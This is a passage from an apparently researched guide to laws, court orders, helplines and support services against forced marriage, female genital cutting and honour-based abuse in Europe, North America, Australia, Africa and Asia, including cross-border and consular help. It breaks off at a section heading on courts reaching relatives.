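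In an emergency in Norway, the head of the local child protection service, the head's deputy or the prosecuting authority can ban a child from leaving the country. Under *Lovvedtak 4 (2025–2026)* (Stortinget, 2025), the text that parliament passed, the ban lapses after six weeks unless the service has asked a tribunal for a longer one. The tribunal can then ban the child from leaving for up to six months and renew the ban for up to six months while the danger lasts. Norway's threshold, which is stricter than Sweden's, requires an imminent danger of abuse, serious danger to the child's life or health, or other serious neglect.

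Under the ban, police must also refuse to issue the child a passport and can cancel one the child already has, according to the ministers' annual letter to municipalities in the Norwegian Government's *Er det risiko for ufrivillige utenlandsopphold og negativ sosial kontroll* (2026). Police also decide whether to enter the ban in the Schengen Information System, a database that border guards in much of Europe can check. Without that entry, a family could try to drive to Sweden and fly from there.

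Denmark acted earlier than Norway. Since 2019, a municipality's committee for children and young people has been able to ban a child from leaving the country and have the child's passport withheld or withdrawn. The committee needs reason to believe that the stay abroad would seriously endanger the child's health or development. Denmark also made it a crime for parents to send a child abroad into such conditions, punishable by up to four years in prison. Parents can therefore be prosecuted even if no authority banned the trip beforehand.

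The three Nordic bans protect only children, and Norway's applies only to children who normally live in Norway. Women aged eighteen or over can still get advice from the same specialists.

### Orders for adults in France, Canada and Germany

In France, an adult whose relatives threaten her with a forced marriage can ask a family court judge for a protection order. The judge can order the relatives to stay away from her and, at her request, forbid her from leaving the country. Prosecutors then add the travel ban to a police database that border officers use, so officers can stop her at the airport and she doesn't have to refuse the trip in front of her father.

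French criminal law is more piecemeal. Tricking someone into going abroad to force a marriage on them carries a maximum sentence of three years. Otherwise prosecutors rely mainly on general crimes such as violence. France has no specific offence of FGC, so prosecutors charge it as violence causing mutilation, which carries up to twenty years if the victim is under fifteen and the offender is a parent. French courts can also try people for cutting a girl abroad if she normally lives in France.

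In Canada, the usual preventive tool is a peace bond, a criminal court order that can restrict someone who has not committed a crime. Anyone who reasonably fears that a relative will force a marriage can ask a judge for a peace bond. The judge can order the relative to hand over passports, stay in the area and stop arranging the wedding, normally for up to a year. A relative who refuses to enter into the bond can be jailed. A woman who doesn't want her father taken to criminal court may prefer a civil family violence order, if her province offers one.

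Since 2015, it has been an offence in Canada to celebrate, assist or take part in a wedding knowing that someone is marrying against their will. Months of threats before any ceremony fall outside this offence but may amount to other crimes. Taking a child who lives in Canada abroad for a forced marriage or FGC is also an offence.

Germany made forced marriage a separate crime in 2011 and FGC in 2013. The marriage offence carries between six months and five years in prison and includes taking someone abroad by force, threats or deception to marry them off. Family courts can restrict parents who endanger a child, and the authorities can refuse a passport to someone who plans to have a girl cut abroad. The government also issues a "letter of protection" in several languages, which explains the penalties for FGC. A mother can take it on a family visit and show it to relatives who want her daughter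 cut.

Neither Germany nor Canada has a national unit comparable to the British one. In Germany, a referral usually goes to the national women's helpline or a regional charity that runs secret shelters for young women. In Canada, it often goes to a local legal clinic, so a good contact in Toronto may not be able to help someone in Halifax.

### Criminal law and funded support in Australia

A specific offence doesn't ensure that victims come forward. In June 2022, Sweden criminalised "honour oppression", a pattern of offences committed to protect a family's honour. The Swedish Government reports 69 complaints in 2025, 66 of them about girls or women. An evaluation by Sweden's crime prevention council found few complaints, prosecutions or convictions, and little sign that police investigations had improved the victims' situation. Some victims may not know about the law, and others may be afraid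 to report their parents.

Australia made forced marriage a federal crime in 2013, but nobody went to prison for it until 2024, when a court in Victoria sentenced a mother who had made her daughter, Ruqia Haidari, marry. Haidari's husband had killed her within months of the wedding. For years, victims also had to go through the police to get government-funded support.

The Australian Department of Social Services' *Forced marriage stream trial* sets out the rules of an earlier scheme that the Australian Red Cross ran. To enter the trial, a client had to meet the Australian Federal Police, who had to find a reasonable suspicion of a forced marriage or a risk of one. She also had to be a citizen or permanent resident, or have a visa that allowed her to stay. Once in the trial, she could get help without taking part in a criminal case.

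An evaluation on the website of the Australian Department of Social Services found that loosening the scheme's tie to criminal justice had reduced clients' stress and fear of the police. It also found strong support for other ways into the scheme. A compulsory police assessment could deter a girl who wants to avoid a wedding but doesn't want her mother arrested.

The Australian Department of Social Services' *Forced Marriage Specialist Support Program* no longer has that requirement. Victims don't have to speak to any law enforcement agency or pursue a criminal case, but if they want a prosecution, their caseworker will support them through it. The older trial document is still on the department's website, so someone who finds it first could wrongly tell a victim that she must go to the police.

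Life Without Barriers (2025), the charity that runs the new national programme, launched it in January 2025. People can refer themselves or be referred by a community group or agency, and there is no time limit on support. The help can include accommodation, counselling, medical treatment, English classes, and referral to legal and migration advice. The government set aside 12.1 million Australian dollars over five years (AAP, *Support program to help combat modern day slavery*), or about 2.4 million a year for the whole country.

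The programme also offers family mediation "where appropriate and safe to do so". Mediation might help when parents are hesitant and a respected uncle could change their minds, but not when relatives would punish her for telling a stranger.

My Blue Sky, run by the legal centre Anti-Slavery Australia, gives legal and immigration advice. SBS's *What is forced marriage and what support is available in Australia* also describes a way to get help through the Salvation Army for people who don't want to report to the police. The police are still needed when someone is about to board a plane, because a caseworker can't stop her relatives at the gate.

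Civil protection has improved less than casework. Australian family courts can forbid a child's removal from the country and put her name on an airport watchlist. Adults have no equivalent provisions, according to the National Domestic and Family Violence Bench Book, a guide for Australian judges, although they can apply for protection under family violence laws. Some states and territories describe forced marriage more explicitly in these laws than others do, so a case may be harder to argue in Perth than in Melbourne.

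### The United States

In the United States, FGC on a girl under 18 is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, and most states have their own laws against it. Congress first banned it in 1996. In 2018 a federal judge in Michigan dismissed charges under that ban, ruling that the constitution left this crime to the states. Congress responded with a new version, which took effect in January 2021 and applies when the offence has a link to interstate or foreign commerce, such as travel or payment. The federal law also covers taking a girl abroad to have her cut.

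The United States has no comparable federal law making it a crime to force someone to marry. Some states have made it a crime, and elsewhere prosecutors may have to use laws on kidnapping, assault or threats. The minimum marriage age also varies by state. More than a dozen states ban marriage under 18, while others allow exceptions.

A victim can ask a state court for a domestic violence order, but the court may require evidence of violence or threats, and relentless family pressure doesn't always qualify. In some states a sixteen-year-old needs an adult to apply for her. Because of these limits, non-profit organisations do much of the specialist work. The Tahirih Justice Center, which gives legal help to immigrant survivors of violence, runs a national project on forced marriage. Unchained At Last helps people to avoid or leave forced marriages.

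The US federal government advertises a tip line for FGC, which Homeland Security Investigations answers. This agency investigates cross-border crime and is part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which also detains and deports people who have no right to remain in the country.

The tip line may be a sensible call for a US citizen who hears that her cousin is taking his daughter abroad to be cut. But an undocumented mother who calls to protect her daughter from her in-laws would be giving an immigration enforcement agency information about her own household. Callers can stay anonymous, but a useful tip probably includes the girl's name, her address and the date of the flight, all of which lead back to the mother.

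She may have a claim to legal status. The U visa is for victims of certain crimes, including FGC, who help the authorities investigate. But an agency has to certify her help, the wait for a visa can last years, and reporting a crime doesn't itself protect anyone from deportation. In early 2025, ICE also withdrew guidance telling its officers to take particular care with immigrant victims of crime. If the cutting is not imminent, she should speak to an immigration lawyer or a non-profit such as Tahirih before she contacts the tip line. If it is about to happen, the emergency services are the quickest way to protect the girl.

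### What EU law will require by June 2027

The European Union adopted Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, in May 2024. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law. They must punish FGC, including coercing or procuring a girl or woman to undergo it, with a maximum sentence of at least five years. They must also punish forcing an adult or child to marry, and luring someone to another country for that purpose, with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

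These are minimum standards, and some countries already exceed them. The Netherlands did not when the EU adopted the Directive, because its general offence of coercion carried a maximum sentence of two years. States must also let courts treat an offender's intent to protect or restore a family's "honour" as an aggravating circumstance. This may matter more in practice than a new offence, because honour-based abuse often consists of ordinary crimes such as assault and threats.

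The Directive requires each state to have a free national helpline, open day and night, that gives victims information and advice. For violence against women, the line must be available on the common number 116 016, as well as any number the country already uses. The Directive doesn't require a specialist helpline for forced marriage or honour-based abuse, so a state could meet the requirement with a general line whose staff know little about forced marriage.

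Denmark has opted out of EU rules in this area, and Norway is not an EU member, so neither has to connect the number. Both can choose to follow the Directive.

### Where 116 016 works

The number already connects callers to national services in several countries, including Sweden, Finland and Germany. In Sweden it reaches Kvinnofridslinjen, a women's line that is free, anonymous and open 24 hours a day. In Finland it reaches Nollalinja, which is also open 24 hours a day and helps anyone who has experienced violence in a close relationship, including men (checked May 2026). Callers reach the service in the country they are calling from, so someone who crosses the river from Haparanda in Sweden to Tornio in Finland will get Finnish advice instead of Swedish.

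Sweden changed its helpline number to 116 016 in late April 2025, according to slides by the Nationellt centrum för kvinnofrid (2025), the centre at Uppsala University that runs the line. In August 2026, Mid Sweden University's *Links to various support resources* still listed the old number, so contacts can be out of date even on a page that students have good reason to trust.

Uppsala's centre also runs Rätt att välja ("Right to Choose"), a separate line for people living under honour-based control. Many callers describe more than one abuser, such as their parents and other relatives, so it is a better first choice than the general women's line for a young man whose family is choosing his wife, or a woman whose brothers follow her to work. Informationsverige's *Contact details for public authorities and other organisations* explains that Swedish helplines can bring in interpreters if callers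 name their language and stay on the line.

A county board in Östergötland used to run a separate Swedish helpline for professionals. The Swedish Government's instructions, *Uppdrag att utveckla regionalt stöd*, moved that work to Uppsala from 1 July 2026. Older leaflets may still give the Östergötland board's contact details.

The common number, 116 016, works only within the countries that have connected it. Find a Helpline, an international directory, lists Sweden's Kvinnofridslinjen as reachable only from inside the country. *List of helplines in 46 countries*, from WAVE, a European network of women's organisations, warns that several national lines have the same restriction. A Swedish girl whose parents have taken her to Somalia therefore can't rely on 116 016, even with a Swedish phone.

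Norway's equivalent is 116 006, a 24-hour line for adults who have experienced violence or abuse (checked April 2026). It differs from Sweden's number by one digit, and children in Norway have a separate line, 116 111. Someone who has only heard that Europe has a common number could easily give a girl in Oslo the wrong one.

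## What help exists where there is no specific law, or it is not enforced?

Legal protection can be missing or weak in four ways, and the difference affects whom a person can safely call. In some countries no law names the harm, and officials treat it as a matter for families or communities. In others no law names it, but officials accept that general offences such as assault, kidnapping or child abuse cover it. Some countries have a specific law that police and prosecutors rarely use. In some places the law, or the way officials apply it, favours relatives, for example by shortening the sentence of a man who kills his sister over the family's honour. Police may do nothing if they think they have no law to apply, and can themselves endanger the person seeking help if they side with the family.

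A country can punish one form of abuse and treat another leniently. For example, federal Iraq punishes relatives who force someone to marry but allows reduced sentences for some honour killings.

| Place | Harm | Legal position | What a person can try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | FGC | No ban, despite a regional court's order | Survivors' helpline and centres; police if someone is holding a girl |
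| Mali | FGC | No ban; general assault law | No confirmed public contact |
| Somalia | FGC | Constitutional ban, some state laws, national bill pending | Child helpline; local women's groups |
| India | FGC | General law only | National child helpline; survivors' groups |
| Indonesia | FGC | Health regulation with no criminal penalty; general law | Local protection offices for women and children |
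| The Gambia | FGC | Ban since 2015, under challenge in court | Police; children's line; survivors' groups |
| Pakistan | Forced marriage, honour killing | Specific laws, poorly enforced | High courts, lawyers, shelters |
| Federal Iraq | Forced marriage, honour killing | Forced marriage an offence; reduced sentences for some killings | Family protection police, with caution; women's organisations |
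| Kurdistan Region of Iraq | Forced marriage, honour killing | Specific domestic violence law | Government directorate and shelters |
| Iran | Forced marriage, honour killing | Consent required; lighter penalties for fathers and some husbands | Lawyers; state welfare services, with caution |
| Afghanistan | Forced marriage, honour killing | Decree against forced marriage, but no working protection system | Trusted people, discreet local services, flight |

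### Sierra Leone and Mali have no ban on FGC

About 83 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 in Sierra Leone have undergone FGC, according to *The Fight for Dignity*, an article by the African human rights law group IHRDA. FGC is often part of initiation into the Bondo, a women's society that prepares girls for adulthood. In UNFPA's *The Law Stalled, but we won't* (2025), the survivor Alberta Beatrice Kargbo recalls that adults told her about the clothes, the food and the dances, but not about the cutting. A girl who doesn't know she will be cut has no reason to ring a helpline beforehand. An aunt or teacher who hears that an initiation is coming may have to ask what it will involve.

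Members of Kadijatu Balaima Allieu's community in Sierra Leone held her against her will, cut her and confined her for several days. The authorities could have investigated the abduction without a law on FGC, but they failed to find or prosecute the people responsible. Allieu and two organisations took the state to the ECOWAS Court (2025), which hears human rights complaints against West African governments. In July 2025 the court ruled that Sierra Leone had violated her rights, partly by failing to ban FGC. It ordered the government to pass a ban, investigate the attack and pay her the equivalent of $30,000.

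In its defence, the government had pointed to a Child Rights Bill that would make FGC a crime. Parliament passed the bill without the ban on 3 July, five days before the judgment. The ban would have protected only girls under 18. The president signed the bill in October, as Amnesty International records in *The State of the World's Human Rights; Sierra Leone 2025*. The court's order still stands, but the judges can't enact a ban themselves.

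Sierra Leone's government now prefers persuasion to legislation. Its *National report submitted pursuant to Human Rights Council resolutions 5/1 and 16/21* (2026) calls practices such as FGC "structurally difficult to legislate effectively against". The government is developing a strategy to reduce FGC among children by 20 per cent over five years through agreements with traditional leaders and the women who do the cutting. An earlier strategy, for 2016 to 2020, was never approved, according to Migrant Women Press' *FGM survivor calls on ‘diaspora women’ after historic court ruling* (2026).

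Still, some communities in Port Loko, Moyamba and Tonkolili districts have held initiations without cutting. A mother there might persuade a grandmother to accept this if the grandmother cares more about Bondo membership than about the cut. That won't work if the grandmother thinks the cut is the purpose of initiation.

Sierra Leone's main specialist contact is the Rainbo Initiative, a national charity for survivors of sexual and gender-based violence. Its free, confidential line is 599 (checked June 2026). Find Helpline's *Rainbo Initiative Helpline* describes counselling, safety planning and nine centres that offer medical care. The listing doesn't mention FGC, so a caller should ask what staff can do before a cutting as well as after.

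If someone is holding a girl or about to take her away, the number to call is the police line, 900 (checked April 2026). It is probably quicker than the general emergency number, 112, which goes first to the ambulance service. Essa (2026) explains in *Emergency Numbers in Sierra Leone* that the telecoms regulator is still working on routing 112 calls to other agencies. The caller should describe the abduction, threats or injury, because an officer may not regard FGC itself as a police matter. Allieu's case is a reason to have another plan as well as calling the police.

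Mali has no specific ban either, and roughly nine in ten women there have undergone FGC. Prosecutors could in principle use the general law on assault. In 2021, IHRDA and its partners brought a case against Mali at the ECOWAS Court, and IHRDA describes the case as still pending. Mali left ECOWAS in January 2025, so even a favourable judgment may have little effect.

As of December 2026, we could not confirm a safe public contact for someone facing FGC in Mali. We do not list an unconfirmed number because a wrong one could connect the caller to a stranger who knows the family. A relative abroad could ask the UNICEF or UNFPA office in Bamako which local organisation takes individual cases, but neither office is an emergency service.

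### In Somalia, the law depends on the state

Somalia's constitution prohibits FGC, but no national law enforces the prohibition. In 2024, Galmudug became the first member state to make FGC a crime, and Jubaland followed in April 2025 (Datta and Nur, 2025, *Breaking the silence*). South West State's president signed a law against FGC on 27 December 2025, according to SDN's *National Anti FGM Bill Passed South-West Sate of Somalia Federal*. Despite the word "National" in that title, the law applies only within the state.

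Somalia's federal cabinet approved a national bill in November 2025, but Dawan Africa (2025) noted that Parliament still had to pass it. *Somali Parliament Speaker Urges Faster Work On Bills Protecting Women and Children* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the speaker of the lower house was still pressing a committee to finish its bills on women and children. Self-governing Somaliland adopted a policy against FGC in 2024, but the policy doesn't make FGC a crime.

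Someone trying to protect a niece in Kismayo, in Jubaland, can cite a specific law against FGC. In Mogadishu, they would have to rely on the constitution and the general offence of causing hurt, which Orchid Project (2018), a charity that campaigns against FGC, found to apply throughout Somalia and Somaliland. They should also check which kinds of cutting a state's law covers, because some campaigners want bans that leave out less severe forms, and relatives may say they plan only a small cut.

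Somalia opened its first national child helpline in November 2025. At the launch, Dawan Africa (2025) reported that calls to the number, 116, were free for children and parents. *Introducing the National Child Helpline in Somalia* (Kona, 2025) explains that many of the country's hotlines depend on short-term projects and don't last. The national line is meant to solve that problem, but it is new, and whether it is still running needs checking.

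The child helpline is poorly suited to an adult woman whose in-laws want her cut before a wedding. In Somaliland, the authorities and UNFPA opened a 24-hour gender-based violence helpline in Hargeisa in 2021, which could suit her if it is still running. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has a Mogadishu number, 2772 (checked May 2026), but it mainly serves refugees and asylum-seekers there, so a Somali citizen living at home may not qualify.

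Local organisations may know a trusted elder or midwife who can intervene. UNFPA's *Somalia 2025 Country Snapshot* lists UNFPA's partners there, including the Ifrah Foundation, Save Somali Women & Children and the Somali Women Development Center. These partners are a sensible place to ask, though those that run public campaigns may have no caseworkers for individual families.

### India and Indonesia rely on general law

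In India, FGC is best documented among the Dawoodi Bohras, a Shia Muslim community, where relatives typically have girls cut at about age seven. India has no specific ban on FGC, but in 2018 the government's chief lawyer told the Supreme Court that existing laws on bodily harm and sexual offences against children made it a crime. The court referred the dispute to a larger bench that year, so anyone advising a family should check for a later ruling.

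General law can be enough to prosecute, but officials may still not recognise the harm. A police constable in Mumbai, for example, may never have heard of FGC. India's women's ministry told the court that no official data supported the existence of FGC in the country, only months before the government's lawyer told the same court that it was a crime.

A mother there whose mother-in-law plans to take her daughter to a cutter can ring the national child helpline. She should say that someone intends to cut the girl's genitals, and when, rather than rely on the community's own word for the practice. If she isn't ready to involve officials, a survivors' group such as Sahiyo may help her think through how to refuse, but it can't physically stop anyone from taking the girl.

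In 2006, Indonesia's health ministry told medical staff not to perform FGC. It issued rules on how to perform it in 2010 and withdrew them in 2014. A 2024 government regulation calls for an end to the practice among babies and young children but sets no criminal penalty, so prosecutors would have to use the general laws on assault or child protection. They may hesitate if the procedure was a prick that left no visible injury, or if a midwife did it at the parents' request.

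In a 2013 national survey, about half of Indonesian girls aged 11 and under had undergone FGC, many as babies. The person who needs advice is therefore often a pregnant woman, and her most useful step may be to tell the midwife before the birth that she doesn't consent to FGC. If relatives threaten to take the baby elsewhere for it, she can contact the local government's protection office for women and children. She may need to tell the staff about the threat as well as the planned procedure, since some may see the procedure as harmless.

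### The Gambia and Pakistan have laws that often go unused

The Gambia banned FGC in 2015, with penalties of up to three years in prison, or life if the girl dies. The first convictions came only in 2023, when a court fined three women for cutting infant girls. A prominent imam paid the fines and campaigned for repeal. In March 2024, 42 members of parliament voted to advance a repeal bill. *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban* (Touray, 2026) describes the months of organising that followed, before parliament rejected the bill 34 to 19 in July.

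Opponents of the ban then went to the Supreme Court. The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026) reports that the judges heard government and medical witnesses in July 2026. allAfrica's *Female Genital Mutilation* (2026) reports that the challenge was still open in August, and no judgment seems to have followed. An adviser should check whether the ban still stands before relying on it. If the court strikes it down, general laws on injury may still apply, but families and police could reasonably take the ruling as permission.

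The August article also reports that a one-month-old girl bled to death after being cut in 2025, ten years into the ban. The law allowed police to charge three women, but only after she had died.

Police in The Gambia have a clear legal basis to stop a cutting while the ban stands. Find Helpline's *Helplines in Gambia* appears to list only a line for children and young people, and no safe public helpline for adult women could be confirmed as of December 2026. A local group, Women in Liberation and Leadership, launched regional networks of survivors in October 2026, according to The Point's *WILL launches Regional Survivor Network to strengthen fight against FGM* (2026). These networks could help people find someone trustworthy nearby, but anyone in immediate danger shouldn't depend on them.

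Pakistan's laws are more extensive. A 2011 federal law made it a crime to coerce a woman into marriage, punishable by at least three years in prison. Another offence covers handing over a girl to settle a dispute between families. The marriage offence does not cover men, though general laws on threats and confinement still apply.

Pakistan's provinces set much of the rest of the law. Sindh raised the minimum marriage age to 18 for both sexes in 2013, and Islamabad did so in 2025. Other provinces kept the minimum for girls at 16 for longer, and some have been changing their laws. A lawyer in Karachi, which is in Sindh, may therefore be able to stop a 17-year-old girl's wedding because of her age alone. Elsewhere, the lawyer may need to check the current provincial law or show that the girl doesn't consent.

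Pakistani law allows a murder victim's heirs to forgive the killer, and in honour killings the heirs are often the killer's own parents. Since 2016, someone convicted of an honour killing must receive a life sentence even if the family forgives him, but prosecutors have to prove the motive. A brother who claims that he killed his sister in a dispute over land may still escape punishment if the family forgives him. The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan continues to count hundreds of honour killings a year.

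A woman in Lahore who has married against her family's wishes can ask the high court for protection. An adult woman doesn't need her father's permission to marry, but her relatives may accuse her husband of kidnapping her, so she should keep the marriage certificate and get a lawyer before she goes to a police station. Many districts have government shelters, but these often require a court order and may limit a resident's movements, so a private shelter such as Dastak in Lahore can be better to call first. GNWS, a global network of women's shelters, runs Lila.help, an international directory of helplines and shelters, but the details of any service need checking before she leaves home.

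### Iraq has two systems

Federal Iraq's personal status law punishes forced marriage, but the country's penal code limits the sentence to three years for a man who kills his wife or a close female relative after catching her in adultery. "Honourable motives" can also reduce the sentence for other killings. Iraq has no comprehensive federal law on domestic violence. A 2025 amendment lets couples choose a Shia religious code for marriage and divorce, so a woman's lawyer has to find out which rules apply to her.

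The Kurdistan Region, which has its own parliament, has by contrast stopped its courts from treating honourable motives as a reason for leniency in crimes against women. Its 2011 domestic violence law also bans forced marriage and FGC, and the regional government runs several shelters and a directorate to combat violence against women.

A woman in Mosul may consider going to Erbil, the Region's capital, about 80 kilometres away, because of the difference in law. She would have to get through a checkpoint, a shelter may want a judge's order before admitting her, and her relatives may have contacts on both sides of the checkpoint. She should speak to a women's organisation that works in Erbil before travelling. If she can't leave federal Iraq, she could contact the family protection police, but a local lawyer or women's organisation is better placed to judge whether that office is safe for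 her.

### Iran and Afghanistan can punish the person who flees

Iran's civil code requires consent to marriage, but girls can marry at 13 with their father's permission, and younger if a court agrees. A girl who refuses therefore has a legal argument, but she must defy her father, whose permission the law recognises.

Under Iran's criminal law, a father who kills his child is exempt from the death penalty that murderers normally face. In 2020, Romina Ashrafi, aged about 14, was killed by her father after she left home with a man, and a court sentenced him to nine years in prison. The penal code also exempts a husband from punishment in some circumstances if he finds his wife having sex with another man and kills her.

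Iran's state welfare organisation has an emergency phone service and some safe houses that can help. But a girl who has run away with a boyfriend faces an extra legal risk in using them, because sex outside marriage is a crime. She should speak to an independent lawyer, if she can reach one, before telling any official about the relationship. If her father is about to kill her, though, the legal risk of making an emergency call may be smaller than the risk of not calling.

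Afghanistan has a specific rule against forced marriage. The Taliban's leader issued a decree in December 2021 that requires an adult woman's consent to marriage. But the Taliban had abolished the women's ministry, and the special prosecutors, courts and most shelters for women facing violence disappeared. The UN mission reported in 2023 that officials had sent some women to prison, supposedly for their protection, because there were no shelters.

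In January 2026, the Afghan rights group Rawadari published the text of a criminal code for Taliban courts. Under the code, a husband who beats his wife badly enough to cause a wound or bruise faces only 15 days in prison. A woman who repeatedly goes to her father's house without her husband's permission, and stays there despite a court order, can be imprisoned for three months, as can relatives who keep her there. The usual advice to stay with a sympathetic relative can therefore expose both the woman and the relative to punishment.

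The police are not a safe default referral in Afghanistan. Some health workers and local organisations still help women discreetly, but publicising that help could endanger everyone involved. A relative abroad can ask a UN agency or an established Afghan women's organisation how a woman can currently get help, without giving her name or address in the first message.

Leaving Afghanistan can be the only lasting protection, but male guardianship rules make it hard for women to travel alone, and neighbouring Iran and Pakistan sent back more than two million Afghans in 2025. The EU's top court ruled in 2024 that member states may recognise Afghan women as refugees based on their sex and nationality alone. The ruling helps women who have already reached Europe, but it doesn't provide a visa or a way to get there.

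### Is a specific law what matters most?

The best case for specific laws comes from Burkina Faso, which banned FGC in 1996. In *The Impact of Legislation on the Hazard of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*, Ben Crisman and colleagues (2016) compared girls' risk of being cut just before and just after the ban, and estimated that the ban had spared about 240,000 women and girls over ten years. This is good evidence that a ban can work, but Burkina Faso also prosecuted cutters, ran public campaigns and opened a hotline, so a government that only passes a law shouldn't expect the same result.

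Senegal's 1999 ban on FGC had more mixed results. *Legislating Change?* (Shell-Duncan and colleagues, 2013) found that the ban supported people who already wanted to give up the practice. For example, a father reluctant to have his daughter cut could tell his mother that he might go to prison. Among people still committed to FGC, fear of prosecution encouraged secrecy. Secret cutting is harder for neighbours to report, and a family may delay taking a bleeding child to hospital.

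A ban can also move the cutting to another country. Families have taken girls from Burkina Faso to Mali, and from Kenya to several of its neighbours, to avoid prosecution. The bans may still help, since a journey costs money and gives someone more time to notice. But a fall in cutting within the country may overstate the number of girls who escaped it.

Evidence from the Kurdistan Region suggests that FGC can begin to decline before a law bans it. Local activists and the German-Iraqi organisation Wadi were campaigning against FGC there years before the 2011 ban. In a survey about five years after the ban, roughly 45 per cent of mothers but only 11 per cent of their daughters had undergone FGC. Some mothers may have hidden their daughters' cutting because it had become a crime, and a few of the daughters may have been cut later. Even so, the law alone does not easily explain such a large gap,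 because many of the daughters had passed the usual age for cutting before 2011.

It is too early to judge Somalia's state laws by the usual statistic, the share of girls aged 15 to 19 who have undergone FGC. UNFPA reports that this share rose from 97 per cent in 2006 to 99 per cent in 2020, before any of the current state laws existed. Relatives usually have girls cut between the ages of five and nine, so girls who were that age in 2025 won't enter the 15-to-19 group until 2031 at the earliest.

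In Somalia, UNFPA credits local groups that watch for planned cuttings with protecting 645 girls in 2025, up from none in 2024 but far below the target of 2,765. The count comes from the programme itself, and nobody can be sure how many of those girls will remain uncut. Groups like these can help before a national law exists, but they need a neighbour who hears about the plan in time and someone the parents will listen to.

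## Who can help when the danger crosses a border?

Someone at risk has the most options before she leaves the country where she lives. Once relatives have taken her abroad, local law limits what anyone can do for her, and the help she gets from an embassy depends on her nationality.

In 79 per cent of the Forced Marriage Unit's 2025 cases, the victim was still in the UK when the case was referred. Another 85 victims were already overseas, 67 before a marriage and 18 after one. Pakistan accounted for 42 of the 85. The 85 presumably include the Unit's 15 FGC cases, all of which concerned someone abroad, so fewer than 67 people may have been facing a marriage overseas.

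### Before travel

A forced marriage protection order meant to keep a dual national in the country has to make her relatives hand over both her passports. Otherwise her father can surrender the British one and take her out of the country on the other. The British government's *Multi-agency statutory guidance for dealing with forced marriage* adds that a parent's foreign passport may also list a child. The court can forbid relatives from applying for replacements.

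The High Court in London has further powers to protect children and vulnerable adults. Its enforcement officers, known as the Tipstaff, can search a house for passports, by force if necessary, and arrest anyone who disobeys the court's order. The order can also provide for a port alert, so officers at ports and airports look out for the child and her relatives.

A child under 18 can become a ward of court. The High Court then takes on a parent's role and can forbid anyone from taking her out of the country without its permission. The child, a relative or a close friend can apply. A judge is available for urgent applications at 10.30 am and 2 pm on working days. If there is no time to apply, police can keep a child somewhere safe for up to 72 hours without a court order.

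A nineteen-year-old is too old for wardship or this kind of police protection. She can refuse to travel, but her family may punish her for it, so she needs a safe place to stay as well as a court order.

The guidance recommends warning anyone at risk not to go. Some people go because a relative reassures them. In September 2025, a relative allegedly told a woman living in Barcelona that both families would accept her relationship if she flew to Pakistan. Investigators believe her family then took her Spanish passport, confined her to a house and forced her to marry a cousin, according to Sur in English's *Spanish police rescue woman from alleged marriage against her will in Pakistan* (2026).

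If someone can't avoid the trip, she should leave a trusted friend a copy of her passport, the address where she will stay, the name of the head of that household and her return date. She can also sign a statement asking the friend to act if she isn't back by then. She should memorise the emergency numbers, because relatives may take her phone. The guidance also suggests recording something that only she would know, in case her relatives later present another woman of the same age to consular staff in her place.

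### At the airport

She can ask any member of staff for help, preferably where her relatives can't hear. Border Force officers can't stop her from travelling, but their instructions are to ask whether she wants to continue, draw her away from the group if possible and call the airport police immediately. She doesn't need to prove that anyone has planned a wedding.

If an adult tells the police that she doesn't want to fly, the legal position is fairly simple, because nobody can lawfully force her onto the plane. Helping her is harder if she is too frightened to speak. A friend who knows about the danger can ring the police with her name, a description and the flight number, which gives officers a reason to speak to her alone.

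### What an embassy can do

Once she is abroad, consular assistance may be her best chance of getting home. But nobody has a legal right to it, and Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, decides when to provide it. According to the FCDO's *Consular assistance*, staff can't search for missing people, investigate crimes or guarantee anyone's safety in another country. They also have to work within local law, so they can't break into her uncle's house to take her away.

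The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) treats people facing forced marriage as vulnerable and gives them priority. Staff can try to contact them, help them reach a safe place, arrange temporary accommodation and a flight, and issue emergency travel documents if their relatives have their passports. Staff can't issue new full passports.

The FCDO's general page says help will be limited for dual nationals who are in the country of their other nationality. The *Multi-agency statutory guidance for dealing with forced marriage* explains that forced marriage can be an exception if the other country agrees. A British-Pakistani woman in Pakistan should therefore still contact British consular staff. They may be able to help, but Pakistan can insist on treating her only as its own citizen.

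Consular staff normally need consent from someone with parental responsibility before they issue a travel document to a child under 16, but her parents may be the people holding her. Border officers in the country where she is may also want a parent's permission before they let her leave. An English judge can order her parents to consent in writing, which is one reason to involve a lawyer at home early.

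The cost of the journey shouldn't stop anyone from asking for help. The FCDO charges for an emergency travel document and doesn't normally pay people's bills, but the Forced Marriage Unit can help find money for a victim's return. Where it is safe, the Unit tries to get a court to make the relatives pay. A girl with no money might not call if she first found an undated leaflet from Tameside Council, which still says that victims or a friend must pay for the ticket or, in exceptional cases, repay a loan.

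Consular help is also limited where the FCDO advises against all travel, where Britain has no diplomatic presence, or where a visit would endanger staff. Someone in a remote village may have to reach a city before anyone from the embassy can meet her. Even getting to the nearest road can be dangerous if she has no money, doesn't speak the language and can't leave the house alone.

### Are the local police safe to call?

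Local police can reach a woman or girl abroad much sooner than a consular officer can, but they may know her family. The British guidance tells professionals in the UK to work with the Forced Marriage Unit rather than contact foreign police themselves. Those police may side with her relatives, who can then hurt her, move her or bring the wedding forward. The guidance also warns against telling foreign authorities about her past or current relationships, since this could put her in more danger.

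Local police have sometimes helped women escape. In June 2026, police in northwestern Pakistan freed a French woman whose husband had allegedly held her captive for 12 years, after one of her children reached a nearby police station (South China Morning Post, *French woman freed in Pakistan after years of alleged captivity by husband*, 2026). Such cases don't show that it is generally safe to call the police first, because the news is unlikely to cover a woman whom officers hand back to her family. But if a woman thinks her relatives are about to kill her, the police may be the only people close enough to help.

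The Barcelona woman's rescue began when her partner went to the police in Spain in April 2026, about seven months after she had left, according to Gulf News' *Woman rescued and returned to Spain after alleged forced marriage in Pakistan* (2026). Spanish police and the embassy then found her and brought her back. Sur in English reports that Spanish officers in Pakistan carried out the operation. They presumably needed some local cooperation, because police have no general right to enter homes in another country.

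Helping from a distance can be dangerous too. Someone attacked the partner with a knife in Barcelona in December 2025. Police later arrested two men over the forced marriage and suspect them of the attack.

### How courts at home can reach relatives

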